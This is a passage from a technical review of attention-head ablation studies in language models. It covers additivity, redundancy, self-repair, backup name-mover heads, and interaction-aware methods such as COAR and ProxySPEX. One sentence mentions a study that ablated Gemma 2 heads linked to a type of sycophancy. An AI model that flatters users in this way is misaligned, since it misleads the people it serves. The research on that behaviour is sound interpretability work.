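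Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do little individually, contain redundant machinery. But additive effects could produce the same totals, because the extra 33.9 percentage points average less than 1.4 points per head. Ablating the 25 heads while leaving the five induction heads intact would help to decide between these explanations. A loss of about 34% would fit additivity, and a much smaller loss would fit redundancy. The evidence on sparsity is clearer, since five heads, or 3% of the model's heads, account for more than half of the ability, but removing nearly all of it took 21% of the heads.

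*Gotta Catch them all* tested pairs of heads in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, and measured the effect by KL divergence. For one type of sycophancy, ablating L22H9 and L22H3 together produced a divergence 1.74 times the sum of the divergences from ablating each alone. As explained earlier, this ratio can be as high as 2 even if the heads don't interact.

Ablating L22H10 and L22H11 together produced a divergence of 0.004, which is only 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects and less than the 0.011 from ablating L22H11 alone. The two heads may push the logits in opposite directions, so that the effects of removing them largely cancel. The paper interprets them as backups for each other, but backups should give a ratio above 1. Serial dependence is not a good explanation either, because it would not make the joint effect smaller than the effect of removing L22H11 alone. These divergences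 are very small, and even ablating ten heads produced at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer.

### Joint damage in models trained to sort

Ye found much stronger redundancy in ten small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs. He trained them to sort lists of up to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11. He focused on components that had large gradients but did little when ablated individually. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them in a model together lowered it by 43.8 points.

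Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single ablations predict. That figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss per component, but if the effects were additive, the joint loss would equal the sum of the individual losses. He classified 35 heads this way across the ten models, or three to four per model, so the sum would be about 11 points. On that estimate, the joint damage is still about four times the additive prediction.

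The effect of removing components together varied widely between models. In one, removing them individually raised accuracy by an average of half a percentage point, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, individual removals lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and joint removal lowered it by 14, less than the 18 points expected from adding the losses of just two average components. Selecting only components with small individual effects also made redundant ones more likely to be included. Since one misplaced number makes the whole answer wrong, a modest loss of precision could cause a large fall in accuracy.

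A second test is more relevant to searches that remove one component at a time. Ye removed two of these seemingly unimportant components from each model, and sorting accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average. Removing two components with larger individual effects but small gradients lowered it by only 13.9 points. Both drops varied widely across models, but choosing components by their separate effects would often have missed the more damaging pair.

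### From mapped circuits to benchmark scores

Most of these experiments tested heads that researchers already suspected of working together, so they probably overstate how strongly two arbitrary heads interact. Gong and colleagues found that removing the IOI name movers and their backups together caused a loss of 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding their separate losses, while the effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Additivity may therefore be a good approximation for most heads in a random mask but a poor one for the few that perform the task, which are the heads for which Bair and colleagues assume it.

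The size of these interactions on a test such as GSM8K is much less certain. IOI depends on a single next token, whereas a word problem requires a long answer in which different heads may matter at different steps. The measured interaction also depends on the score used. Removing both L8H6 and L5H5 lowers the IOI logit difference by 1.79, but "Mary" would still lead "John" by about 1.9 on average, so measuring accuracy instead could miss much of the damage and the interaction between the two heads.

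## Whether other heads take over after an ablation

Two heads can interact because one changes its output when the other is missing. After a head is ablated, later components can restore part of its contribution to the answer, which is called self-repair. The measured loss is the head's contribution minus this repair, so ablation understates the importance of any head that others compensate for. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that the three IOI name movers together add 2.52 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Removing all three lowers the difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, which is about a ninth of their contribution.

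Self-repair does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of each layer's importance when the model completes factual statements. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

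"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, which it calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The later attention layer seems to take over from the ablated one, whereas the MLPs seem only to suppress the token less.

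In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to normalisation, as described earlier, and partly to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report that the study concluded self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They argue that it does have one, the brake. Gong and colleagues instead look for replacements for the ablated head.

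### Searching for heads that grow in importance

Gong and colleagues call their two-test method, introduced earlier, conditional co-ablation. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the main heads are missing:

score of head *u* = *E*(effect of removing *u* without the main heads) − *E*(effect of removing *u* from the intact model)

*E* measures the change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the second term stops a head from scoring highly just because it was always important.

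For IOI, the main heads were the three name movers, and the method ranked the other 141 heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup from the original study's list of eight above a randomly chosen unlisted head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where guessing gives 0.5). The best attribution score computed from the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. The method's top eight heads included four of the listed backups, and its top 20 included six.

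The original study found these backups by removing the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five heads using only the intact model, and the AUC on that list was 0.983. They also got an AUC of 0.93 by ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, so the intact model contains more information about backups than the figure of 0.665 suggests. This is consistent with their proof about dormant backups, which covers only scores that treat each head separately.

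The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the main heads, the average AUC was only 0.40.

The interaction is mainly between the two groups of heads. Removing both groups causes a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate losses. Removing the eight backups alone causes a loss of only 0.30, and removing the other group alone, 0.28, so the interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72. Within each group, the separate losses nearly add up to the joint loss.

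To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random results varied widely. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient score lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a listed backup. Freezing would also stop a head that lowers the logit difference from doing so less after the ablation. The test therefore shows that a response matters, but not whether heads take over the name movers' work or just become less harmful.

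The results are weaker outside the listed backups. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of IOI heads in turn, using three kinds of prompt for each group. They froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The method's ranking correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only +0.123. The correlation was only +0.204 even for the name movers.

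They also tested eight other models on repeated text. In every model, removing the top four induction heads plus ten heads the method chose did more damage than removing the top four plus ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. Choosing the ten heads by a gradient score from the intact model worked just as well, with an average factor of 6.9, so these results do not show that removing the main heads first helps to find the others.

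### Opposition that an ablation releases

Ahmad and colleagues studied how four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They tested units smaller than heads, namely single MLP neurons and single directions in which a head or an MLP writes.

In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. That figure comes from replacing the neurons' values with their values on the partner statement, which removes the right signal and adds a wrong one. If the response is linear, only removing the right signal would have about half the effect.

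They describe any change to one of these core neurons as a dose:

dose = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the value the experimenter sets, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Leaving it at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the verdict further towards "false" than the false statement would. If the values were 5 and 4, zero ablation would be a dose of −9.

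So the same ablation method gives a different dose on every prompt. Mean ablation of the name mover L9H6 has a median dose of about 0, but the dose is below −1 or above +1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit contributes to the verdict at each dose. They replaced the unit's value with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. Their affine law says that this contribution follows a straight line:

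contribution = own + γ · dose

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B has a slope of −0.73. On true statements, its fitted contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a neutral dose and +0.40 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who neutralised the core would see the margin recover by 0.73 through this neuron, but only because the neuron was lowering the margin less than before.

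Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Separate evidence for linearity comes from lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, which explained 65% to 91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. However, joining the measured points with line segments predicted the responses at half doses better than a single straight line did, so the response is slightly curved. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law fails, so it does not apply to many zero ablations.

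Counterweights may also not usually predominate, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They tested only one kind of question and read the answer from a single token.

### The IOI backups one by one

Both accounts cover the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's effect before and after removing the three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 with their outputs from a prompt with the two names swapped. The table combines the results. The first two columns of figures show how much the logit difference falls when the head is removed, so a negative figure means that removing the head raises the logit difference.

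| Head | Loss with name movers present | Loss with name movers removed | Interaction | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 (like a name mover) | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 (like a name mover) | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 | −0.004, not reliable |
| L9H0 (like a name mover) | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 | not tested |
| L10H6 (like a name mover) | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 | −0.012, not reliable |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 | not tested |
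| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 | −0.886 |

Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, but ablating the name movers hardly changes three of those four. This seems to contradict both the label "backup" and Gong and colleagues' results.

This is partly because the original study chose the eight heads whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were ablated, without requiring that the effect had grown. L10H10 and L10H1 copy the name about as much before the ablation as after, so they work alongside the name movers rather than replacing them.

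Removing the three name movers does not change the input to the backups L9H0 and L9H7, because two of the name movers are in the same layer as these heads and the third is in the next layer. These two backups therefore cannot respond, and the extra loss from freezing all eight must come from the other six.

The type of ablation probably explains less. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with different names. When Gong and colleagues switched to mean ablation or resampling, their AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. But their resampling gave a head the same random activation on every prompt, so it does not reproduce the paired design that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

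The difference in what the two studies measured matters more. Gong and colleagues' score covers the whole vocabulary, and for every listed backup, less than 1% of the effect it records lies in the difference between the two names. A head can therefore score highly while its effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" barely changes. For the logit difference itself, they reported averages. Removing a backup lowered it by 0.05 with the name movers present and by 0.10 without them. The table's averages for the same eight heads are 0.06 and 0.19, so backups grow in importance on average in both studies. In the table, L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of the growth.

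The results for L10H6 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues single it out as a dormant backup whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, but its slope is not reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues note that all ten of the later heads they tested respond reliably under a second method of setting the reference point.

### Replacement or release

By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measure, the larger response to the ablation is that heads suppressing the correct answer suppress it less. L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model, and its interaction with the name movers (+1.52) is larger than those of all eight backup heads combined (+1.06). L11H2, the backup head that changes most, also lowers that logit in the intact model.

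The split is more even when measured by direct contributions. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of about 1.1 for each group. The backups as a group already supported "Mary" before the ablation, so they were not opponents released by it.

A negative slope does not show that a head is a counterweight either, because a head that goes from helping a little to helping a lot also has one. Ahmad and colleagues nonetheless describe all seven IOI heads that follow their law as counterweights. Their stronger claim is that the response is proportional and already built into the model, rather than switched on by damage. An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports this. They scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, and the average loss from removing a backup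 rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This rise is almost linear, whereas if the backups switched on late, the loss would stay flat and then jump.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both responses together, using the identity

loss = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

Retrieval heads do the name movers' job in other models. After ten of them were ablated, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 of the logit difference. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression in heads that, like L10H7, lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. Another 0.51 came from the backup response, which is the net change in every other head and MLP, and the remaining 0.14 came from normalisation. The backup share may be too high because it includes any MLP that only stopped opposing the answer.

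Gupta and colleagues also removed similar contributions from Pythia models of different sizes and then fixed the responding heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The table gives results for three of the six sizes.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss with all heads free to respond | Loss with backups fixed | Loss with backups and suppressing heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
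| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovered fully from the damage, mostly through reduced suppression. The largest, the 12B model, recovered from about a third of it, and backup heads mattered more. Its backup response was also spread across more heads. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1B model.

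Weaker repair in larger models counts against the earlier suggestion that a 14-billion-parameter model has more capacity to compensate for missing heads. If larger models do tend to lose more points when five heads are ablated, another possible explanation is that the heads are no more important than in a small model, but less of the damage is repaired. So far, the evidence for weaker repair in larger models comes only from the IOI task in two model families.

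### What each account means for additivity

Head effects can still add up when there is self-repair. Suppose heads A and B each add 1 to the answer's score, and a later head C subtracts half of their combined contribution. With all heads intact, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing A or B lowers it to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the separate losses of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the joint loss of 1. Each loss is half of what the head contributed, but A and B still rank equally.

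The effects of removing A and C are not additive. Removing C raises the score by 1 and removing A lowers it by 0.5, so adding these effects predicts a gain of 0.5 from removing both, but the score stays at 1. The interaction is +0.5, which is positive even though A and C are not redundant, as with the negative name movers.

If C is instead a standby head that makes up any shortfall, up to a maximum of 1, the intact score is 2. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1, so a search that removes one head at a time would miss both.

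The IOI name movers are closer to the proportional case. The losses from removing each of the three separately add up to 0.30, and removing them all together gives a loss of 0.28. Proportionality is only approximate in the true/false task. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved some later units by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A linear fit could therefore work reasonably well for a few main heads and still fail when a mask also removes the heads that respond to them.

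### What each account means for sparse localisation

A large loss after an ablation still shows that the removed heads matter. When Bair and colleagues removed five heads from Llama 3.1 8B, its GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points even after any self-repair, so those heads are necessary to that extent. Small losses are much less informative. A search may find no important heads because other heads compensate strongly for the ones it removes, as they do for the name movers.

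The two accounts differ on how many heads perform the task. If other heads take over after an ablation, they are part of the mechanism, and a list of five heads is too short. If the ablation mainly reduces opposition from other heads, the task can still depend on a few components, and the heads that respond are ones that normally work against them. The true/false results fit the second account, since one or two neurons account for much of the verdict and many smaller effects oppose them. IOI shows some takeover and some reduced opposition.

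Neither account has been tested on long answers such as GSM8K solutions. Bair and colleagues' greedy search comes closest because it tests the remaining heads after removing those already chosen, but it still has to start with a head that matters when removed alone. A freezing test would be more direct, but it needs the intact model's outputs at the same token positions. An ablated model that writes its own solution soon produces different text, so researchers would have to measure how well it predicts a fixed solution.

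## Whether models with interactions predict ablations better

The IOI experiments show that particular heads interact, but not how much interactions matter across a transformer's heads. To measure that, researchers ablate many random groups of components, fit a simple model to some of the results, and check how well it predicts the rest. If adding interaction terms greatly improves the predictions, the effects do not simply add up.

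### Held-out R² and the ablation rate

The usual score for such predictions is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

calculated on held-out masks, which played no part in the fit. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The masks must be new because a regression with more heads than masks can fit noise.

Measuring held-out R² tests additivity more directly than measuring the damage from ablating the top heads. In the earlier example of a serial pair, ablating both heads would have confirmed that they matter, even though the regression predicted nearly twice their true joint loss. Held-out R² includes that error for every mask that removes both heads.

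R² still depends heavily on how many heads each mask removes. The table shows the R² of the best additive model for two heads that interact completely, with unlimited masks and no other heads. The values are calculated as 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a redundant pair and 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) for a serial pair, where *p* is the ablation rate.

| Ablation rate | Redundant pair | Serial pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.99 |
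| 10% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The additive model scores 0.99 on the serial pair at 2% because only one mask in 2,500 removes both heads. For the same reason, the redundant pair's low score at 2% would hardly affect the R² of a whole model. A high R² therefore supports additivity only for masks like those in the test.

### COAR: how well additive models can do

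Shah, Ilyas and Madry ran this kind of test in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). They used COAR, the single-example regression mentioned earlier, to predict a model's margin after new random ablations. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual margins for two language models and two image classifiers.

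| Model and data | Components | Masks per example | Correlation, by share ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, BoolQ | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 100,000 | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 at 5% |

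The GPT-2 result is the strongest evidence for additivity here. But a high correlation is easier to reach than a high R², because correlation does not fall when predictions are consistently too high or spread over too wide a range. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, so it is at most about 0.79 for GPT-2 at 1% and 0.44 for Phi-2. These components are also much smaller than attention heads, so the figures may not apply to heads.

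Other results from the same study show that interactions matter. For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues also predicted ablation results by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. The correlation was only 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. If effects added exactly, the single-filter predictions would have been perfect, since the same ablation always gives the same margin on a given example. COAR does better because each of its coefficients averages a filter's effect over many other ablations, and so captures part of the interactions.

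The coefficients also depend on the ablation rate. Those fitted with 5% of the filters removed predicted light ablations better, while those fitted with 10% removed predicted heavy ones better. Both fits would recover the same effects if the effects were exactly additive.

Having too few masks explains only a little of the error. Cutting the number of masks to a fifth lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 from about 0.70 to 0.65, so adding more would probably help only slightly. Milder ablations helped more. When Shah and colleagues halved the filters' outputs instead of zeroing them, the correlation stayed above 0.75 at most ablation rates from 1% to 40%. This fits the earlier argument that effects add up better when the changes are small.

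### A later test on attention heads

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted COAR to heads. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. To ablate a head, they replaced its keys and values from the image with averages over 100 other images and left those from the text unchanged. For each photograph they used 10,000 masks, each ablating 75% of the heads. They fitted an additive model to 80% of the masks and tested it on the rest.

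The average R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across models. An additive model can therefore predict the logit of the right answer well even when most heads are ablated, at least when the answer is one word and the ablation blocks only information from the image.

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that the effects are still not fully additive. They scaled the logit so that it was 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact. If effects added exactly, a set of heads that raised the score to 0.8 when only those heads were intact would lower it to 0.2 when only those heads were ablated. It took many more heads to bring the score below 0.2 than to raise it above 0.8, and the gap widened in larger models. Evidently, other heads can partly replace the ones removed. The high R² does not rule this out, because at an ablation rate of 75% an additive model has an R² of 0.86 even for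 a fully redundant pair of heads.

The task was not concentrated in one or two heads either. For 80% of photographs, ablating any single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the logit by at most 5%. This test could miss important heads that are redundant, but the regression also spread the effect over multiple heads. Kim and colleagues identified the important heads better with ablation rates above 50% than with lower rates. Redundancy would produce this result, because an additive regression gives each head in a redundant pair a score proportional to the ablation rate.

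### How ProxySPEX models interactions

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fitted models that include interactions. They describe the score as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each possible group of heads. Take the redundant pair from the first table in this report, where the model scores 80% if A or B is working and 20% if neither is. Let *a* be +1 when A is on and −1 when it is off, and *b* the same for B. The score is then

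65 + 15*a* + 15*b* − 15*ab*

The 65 is the average score over all four settings. The terms in *a* and *b* are the additive part, and the term in *ab* is the interaction. For a serial pair, the formula is 35 + 15*a* + 15*b* + 15*ab*, so the sign of the interaction distinguishes the two kinds of pair. The energy of a term, its squared coefficient, is the variance it explains when masks turn off half the heads. Here the interaction has a third of the energy, so the best additive model has an R² of 0.67, as in the table above.

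The Möbius terms described earlier contain the same information as the Fourier coefficients, but measure each group's effect against the intact model. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) preferred Fourier coefficients for *SPEX*, an earlier method, because small errors in the scores remain small, whereas the Möbius calculation can amplify them. SPEX assumes only a few interactions matter, but still needs about 20,000 evaluations for 100 components or words.

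ProxySPEX reduces the number of evaluations roughly tenfold:

1. Evaluate the model under random masks that turn off about half the components.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tests on inputs.
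4. If it improves accuracy on held-out data, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

One tree is enough for the redundant pair. It predicts 80 if A is on. If A is off, it predicts 80 when B is on and 20 when B is off, which can be written as 50 + 30*b*. The average of the two branches is 65 + 15*b*, and half the difference between them is 15 − 15*b*. Multiplying that half-difference by *a* and adding the average gives the formula above.

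The method assumes a hierarchy in which a strong interaction among several components comes with strong effects for smaller groups of them. A tree is built one split at a time, so the first split has to improve its predictions. A tree would do poorly on the earlier example, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of three bits are on. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse when strong interactions have no such hierarchy.

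The assumption can hold even for redundant heads. Removing one head of a redundant pair from the intact model has no effect, but each head still has a Fourier coefficient of 15, because the other head is already off in half the masks. Butler and colleagues checked the hierarchy on words and image patches. When they dropped one member from each of the strongest interactions, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. They did not report this check for attention heads.

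### Results on inputs and on heads

The held-out R² results for ProxySPEX are also about inputs. Butler and colleagues hid random words, sentences or image patches and tested how well each method predicted the model's output on 1,000 new masks per example. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that it was limited by leaving out interactions rather than by a lack of data. But words in a sentence affect each other's meaning, so interactions between inputs are little evidence about whether the effects of heads add up.

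Their experiment on heads used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU. They studied three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, counting from one), with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 questions under 5,000 masks and fitted both ProxySPEX and the Lasso. They then used each fit to choose which heads to keep when pruning the group to a given size.

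Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate on the other 111 questions than those pruned with the Lasso, at every size and in every group. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. With 111 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the consistent advantage is more convincing than any single difference. The experiment shows that modelling interactions helps to choose heads for pruning, but not how much better it predicts ablations, because Butler and colleagues did not report held-out R² for the heads.

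Interactions accounted for a larger share of the energy in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. The ablation method may have contributed to this. After zeroing some of a layer's heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the others to compensate, doubling their outputs if half the heads were gone. Suppose a layer had two heads, each with an output of 1. Removing one would double the other, leaving the total at 2, and removing both would reduce it to 0. The heads would look redundant only because of the scaling. The same scaling applied in all three groups, so it could explain the rise with depth only if later layers were more sensitive to it.

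### The direct comparison on arithmetic

Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own additive method on GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B. They ablated each method's five highest-ranked heads and measured how many points accuracy changed.

| Method | Evaluations | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Additive | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
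| Additive | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The additive method did as much damage to arithmetic with fewer evaluations, although it searched more than ten times as many heads. Even at this reduced budget, searching the whole model three layers at a time with ProxySPEX would take about 5,500 evaluations. The additive run may also have been unlucky, since the runs with 300 masks described earlier did more damage on average.

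But Bair and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they gave ProxySPEX only 500 masks, a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues used for a group of this size. Even the smallest budget in the tests on inputs would correspond to about 1,260 masks for 96 heads. Those heads form 4,560 possible pairs, so 500 masks provide little data on interactions.

However, the choice of layers helped ProxySPEX. Bair and colleagues ran it only on layers 14, 15 and 16. If they number these layers the same way as in their head labels, the three layers include both of the main maths heads, L15H13 and L16H21. Any method that finds those two heads would then do well on this test, even if it models interactions poorly. Bair and colleagues accept that ProxySPEX predicts scores more accurately than a Lasso fit, but argue that finding the main heads does not require this extra accuracy.

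### Why the results are compatible

The two studies use their models for different purposes. Bair and colleagues are looking for the few heads whose removal does the most damage. At their low ablation rates, a head with a large individual effect is easy to identify even if the model predicts joint losses badly.

Pruning requires predicting how a transformer will perform after losing most of a group's heads, when it matters much more whether one head can replace another. Suppose heads A and B are redundant, so either one alone provides the same 60 points as both together, while C independently adds 10. An additive model fitted with half the heads off would assign 30 points each to A and B and 10 to C. If there is room for only two heads, pruning by these estimates would keep A and B, for 60 points. Pruning with a model that includes the interaction would keep C and either A or B, for 70 points.

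## Concentration in neurons and in models trained to be sparse

Attention heads are only one way to divide up a transformer. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B outputs 128 numbers, and the model also has about 459,000 neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs. Ablating five heads leaves all of those neurons in place. Arithmetic could depend on a few heads that retrieve the operands and on thousands of neurons that compute the answer. It would then seem concentrated to researchers who studied only heads, even though the computation was spread across many neurons.

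The answer can also change when the smaller units are parts of heads. Suppose a layer has four heads with four output values each, and four of the 16 values each contribute 15 points of accuracy. The table shows two ways to arrange those four values across the heads, scored with the Hoyer index, which runs from 0 (all units matter equally) to 1 (only one unit matters).

| Position of the four values | Heads that matter | Index over heads | Index over values |
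|---|---|---|---|
| All in one head | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One in each head | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.67 |

The values are equally concentrated in both cases, but the heads are at opposite extremes.

A unit can also be a direction in activation space rather than a physical part of the network. If four neurons always rise and fall together, a single direction describes all four. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the most important principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons.

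### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the total effect that the top *k* units carry. The Hoyer index uses all the units:

index = (√*n* − Σ|*x*(*j*)| / √Σ*x*(*j*)²) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of units and *x*(*j*) is the effect of unit *j*. The index depends on *n*, so it is hard to compare between units of different kinds. Three equally important heads out of 12 give 0.70, and 100 equally important units out of 1,024 give 0.71.

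Both measures start from a score for each unit, so they miss redundant heads if the scores come from single ablations.

Researchers can instead look for the smallest set of units that preserves performance when they ablate everything else. This tests the units as a group, but the result can differ from the smallest set whose removal destroys performance. If two heads are redundant, keeping one preserves the ability, but destroying it requires removing both. If two heads work in series, both must be kept, and removing either one destroys the ability. Testing every possible set is impractical, so researchers usually rank units by their individual effects and add them in that order, which may produce a larger set than necessary.

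### Heads compared with random groups of values

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, tested whether heads are a natural unit. They used ViT-B, an image-classifying transformer with 12 heads in each layer. Their method, CODEC, uses gradients to estimate how much each output value in a layer contributes to the score of the predicted class. They added up the contributions within each head and calculated the Hoyer index of the 12 totals. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the same values grouped at random.

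The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. Individual values were much more concentrated, with an index sometimes above 0.5. This resembles the second row of the table above, where a few values matter but lie in different heads. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized".

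This is a reason not to assume that heads are the right unit, but it is weak evidence about arithmetic in a language model. The test measures image classification in general, whereas Bair and colleagues searched for heads that matter more to one ability than to others. It also relies on gradients, which can understate redundant components. In ViT-B, ablating all the attention in a single layer lowered performance by only about 10%, so no layer's attention matters much on its own.

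Melander and colleagues found clearer localisation in ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention heads. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild data, to find groups of channels that contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, from the two groups most closely linked to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only selected channels in a layer, the network could accurately classify only the target class. The channels were necessary, sufficient within their layer, and specific, but recognising one kind of spider is a far narrower task than arithmetic.

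### MLP neurons

Factual recall seems to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Each neuron may contribute a little, or the model may have several routes to the answer and need only one of them. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several paths, which would fit the second explanation, but the number of neurons alone cannot show which is correct.

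The true/false experiments described earlier gave nearly the opposite result: one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. But the tasks differ, because a verdict is a choice between two answers, which one neuron can push either way, while recall requires picking one name from thousands. Neither result bears directly on the five-head ablations, because Bair and colleagues don't count recalling facts as a capability.

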